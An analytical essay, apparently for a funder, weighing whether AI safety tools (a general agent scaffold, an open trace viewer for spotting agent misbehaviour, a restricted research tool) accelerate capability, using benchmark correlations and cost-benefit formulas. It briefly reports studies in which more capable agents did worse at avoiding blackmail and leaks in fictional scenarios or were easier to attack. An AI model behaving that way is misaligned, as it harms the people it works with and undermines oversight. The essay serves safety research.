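Around half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability, and a benchmark's topic was a poor guide to whether it did. For example, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.96.

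A high correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on the safety benchmark. It doesn't mean that every project that raises the safety score also makes models more capable. For example, someone could teach a small model everyday moral norms without improving its mathematics. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. They also left out research on transparency, the closest topic to trace viewers, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

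Later studies of agents had more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models tended to complete more ordinary retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, so it may have depended on which models they tested first.

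In an earlier sample of seven models, resisting harmful tasks seemed to trade off against recognising harmless traces (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random draws of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A funder should therefore distrust a correlation based on only a few models.

One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, tests a skill that trace viewers rely on, because it asks a model to decide whether a stored trace is unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe traces the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction p of the traces is unsafe, a model that calls every trace unsafe scores

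2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the runs are harmful, so a model that flags every run would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower. The nonprofit should therefore report how many harmless runs its viewer flags, as well as how many harmful ones.

Other evidence on whether more capable agents are safer is also mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that computer-use agents generally behave more safely when the underlying model is better at following instructions, although capable agents still act on unchecked assumptions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, several of which give preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Of the 40, 24 measure only safety, so they can't show whether a safety gain came with a capability gain. Albayaydh and colleagues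 are cautiously optimistic because training aimed at safety has made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a design closer to what a funder needs. It reports how much a model's misalignment and capability each change after extra training. If misalignment rises while capability falls by more than five percentage points, it flags the result as possibly confounded. A funder could adapt this by having applicants run the same agents with and without the new tool, and flagging any safety gain that comes with a capability gain of more than five percentage points.

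### A model of safety money that leaks into capability

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, asks when safety funding stops helping. In the model, an organisation arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research. A share ρ of that money advances capability instead:

dλ/dt = α(1 − ρ)rM

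μ = μ₀ + κρrM

Here r is the fee per deal and M is the number of deals per year, so rM is yearly spending. λ is how fast researchers learn to make AI safe, and the first equation gives its rate of increase. μ is how fast the companies' AI projects grow in value, which stands in for capability progress, and μ₀ is that growth rate without any leak. α is how much safety each dollar buys, and κ is how much capability. If spending is $100 million a year and the leaked share ρ is 0.2, $80 million speeds up safety learning and $20 million speeds up capability progress.

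Kapelko then compares how long safety research needs to reach an adequate level with how long it takes before a company has a reason to deploy its AI. In the simpler version of the model, ρ has a critical value above which no amount of money lets safety research finish first. That value is one half if a leaked dollar does as much harm as a safety dollar does good, and one fifth if the leaked dollar does four times as much harm.

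In a stricter version that accounts for how slowly safety knowledge accumulates, safety research with a large enough budget loses the race at any ρ above zero. This is because doubling the budget cuts the time safety research needs by a factor of only about 1.4 but doubles the leak.

Nobody has tested these equations, and Kapelko lists their main quantities as still to be estimated. The definition of ρ is also a problem, because Kapelko takes it from Ren and colleagues' correlations but uses it as a share of money. The correlation for sycophancy is negative, which a share of money can't be. Nor does QuALITY's correlation of 0.89 mean that 89% of the money spent on QuALITY goes into capability. Kapelko also suggests estimating κ from Ren and colleagues' results on interpretability research, but they didn't study interpretability research.

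Kapelko wants funders to pay only for projects whose measured ρ is below a published limit. A trace viewer isn't a benchmark, so it would have no ρ to measure. Kapelko's model is still useful as a warning that a bigger budget can't make up for badly chosen projects, but that warning depends on treating faster capability progress as a harm. In Gan's model, by contrast, a spillover into capability offsets some of the delay that safety research causes.

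### The three proposals in numbers

A rough calculation can help as long as its guesses stay visible. Let B be the safety progress that a tool adds, measured in days of the whole field's work, and A the number of days by which it brings powerful AI forward. Bringing AI forward by a day costs safety researchers a day, so both are in the same unit. The net value is

B − A(1 − c × v).

As before, c is the share of the speed-up that is offset by slower progress later, and v is the value of a later day relative to a present one. Both come from Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*.

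The table keeps his guess of 2 for v and compares his guess of 0.5 for c with 0.1. The values of A and B are invented.

| Proposal | A | B | Net value if c = 0.1 | Net value if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scaffold | 4 | 1 | −2.2 | +1 |
| Open trace viewer | 1 | 3 | +2.2 | +3 |
| Restricted research tool | 0.5 | 2 | +1.6 | +2 |

With c at 0.1, each day of acceleration loses 0.8 days, so the scaffold loses 3.2 days and gains one. With c at 0.5, acceleration loses nothing (0.5 × 2 = 1) and only the safety benefit remains. The university group could therefore make its scaffold look worthwhile by arguing for a higher clawback, and nobody could check that number for years.

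The trace viewer's result depends mostly on how people use it. If only a quarter of the expected safety work happens because most users are debugging, B falls to 0.75 and the net value drops just below zero. For the restricted tool, the main danger is a leak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that capability researchers get hold of it, and that A would then be 3. The expected A is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1,

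and the net value falls from 1.6 to 1.2. If the leak were certain, the net value would be −0.4.

Four days is a large effect for a scaffold. It would have to make AI research 2% faster for 200 days before anyone matched it. If rivals matched it after 20 days, A would be only 0.4. But safety researchers would then have had a similar scaffold within 20 days anyway, so B would fall to 0.1 and the net value would still be about −0.2. The scaffold does less harm if someone else would have built it soon, but it is still not a good use of money.

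The same argument can favour the trace viewer. If companies would soon have built its debugging features but not its searches for misbehaviour, the short lead reduces A and leaves B almost unchanged.

### How other rules would judge them

The formula is a ratio rule with an adjustable threshold. The net value is positive when B / A is greater than the threshold, 1 − c × v, which is 0.8 if c is 0.1 and zero if c is 0.5. A plain ratio rule fixes the threshold at 1, so a tool has to add more days of safety progress than of acceleration.

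Under a minimal-externality rule, a funder looks only at A. A strict version would exclude all three proposals, because each speeds up capability at least a little. The table uses a looser version that allows up to half a day of speedup.

A serial-time rule counts only the safety work that extra people can't speed up. A later day is worth as much as a present one for such work, so v is 1 and the loss from acceleration is A(1 − c). With c at 0.1, the trace viewer's loss is 0.9 days. At least 30% of its three days of safety progress would have to be serial to offset that loss.

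| Rule | General scaffold | Open trace viewer | Restricted research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net value, c = 0.1 | Reject (−2.2) | Accept (+2.2) | Accept (+1.6) |
| Net value, c = 0.5 | Accept (+1) | Accept (+3) | Accept (+2) |
| Ratio above 1 | Reject (0.25) | Accept (3) | Accept (4) |
| At most half a day of acceleration | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Serial time, c = 0.1 | Reject | Accept if at least 30% of B is serial | Accept if at least 23% of B is serial |

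A funder would have to assume an optimistic value for the clawback, c, to accept the scaffold. Even a c of 0.5 isn't enough under the serial-time rule, because the scaffold would still take away two days and add at most one.

The rules also rank the other two proposals differently, because the restricted tool has the better ratio and the trace viewer has the higher net value. If they cost the same and the funder could afford only one, a funder using the ratio rule would choose the tool that does less good. The half-day limit has a similar fault, since a funder applying it would turn down the trace viewer even if it added 30 days of safety progress. The limit suits a funder who doesn't trust anyone's estimate of B.

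People disagree about a number that the serial-time rule depends on. In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares's clearest example of parallel work was a large army of people using transparency tools to study an AI's thinking. On that view, the trace viewer fails the test. A reader answered that parts of interpretability, such as learning how to interpret a new kind of model at all, may have to happen in sequence. Another commenter noted that people may learn which problems to work on only from the results of parallel research, in which case a funder can't separate serial from parallel work in advance.

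### Which inputs an assessor can estimate

A is the easier of the two main quantities to estimate. Tests with a fixed model and enquiries at AI companies provide some evidence, but how much a better agent speeds up AI research is still a guess. An assessor can usually tell an effect of a few hours from one of several days, though, which would often be enough for these proposals.

For B, the assessor can start with researchers' time. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and the trace viewer saves 100 of them a tenth of their time for a year. That is 1% of the field's work, or about 3.7 days of work by the whole field. The estimate assumes that these researchers are of average productivity and spend the saved time on equally useful work. It also treats all their work as parallel, so Soares would give it little weight. A trial with planted faults would show whether the viewer helps people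 find more failures, but not how many days of progress those findings would add.

Forecasts of spending on agents can narrow the range for c. No experiment can measure v in advance, since it depends on what people will do with the later days. But c and v matter only in proportion to A. If c could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the scaffold's net value could range from −3 to +1, while the restricted tool's would stay between 1.5 and 2. An assessor should therefore spend time on the clawback only when a tool might speed up AI by a lot.

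The formula leaves some effects out. One reader of Soares's note thought that a project's effect on when powerful AI arrives was often less important than its effect on the attitudes of the people who will build it. A trace viewer could do more good by making it normal for engineers to check agents than by saving researchers' time, but nobody has a good way to measure that benefit in days.

An assessor who can't estimate B directly can work out how large it would have to be. With c at 0.1, the restricted tool needs to add at least 0.4 days of safety progress, the trace viewer 0.8 and the scaffold 3.2. By the same conversion from researchers' time, 3.2 days is nearly 0.9% of a year's work by the whole safety field. The university group would have to explain how a general scaffold could save that much time for safety researchers who can already use the companies' own scaffolds.
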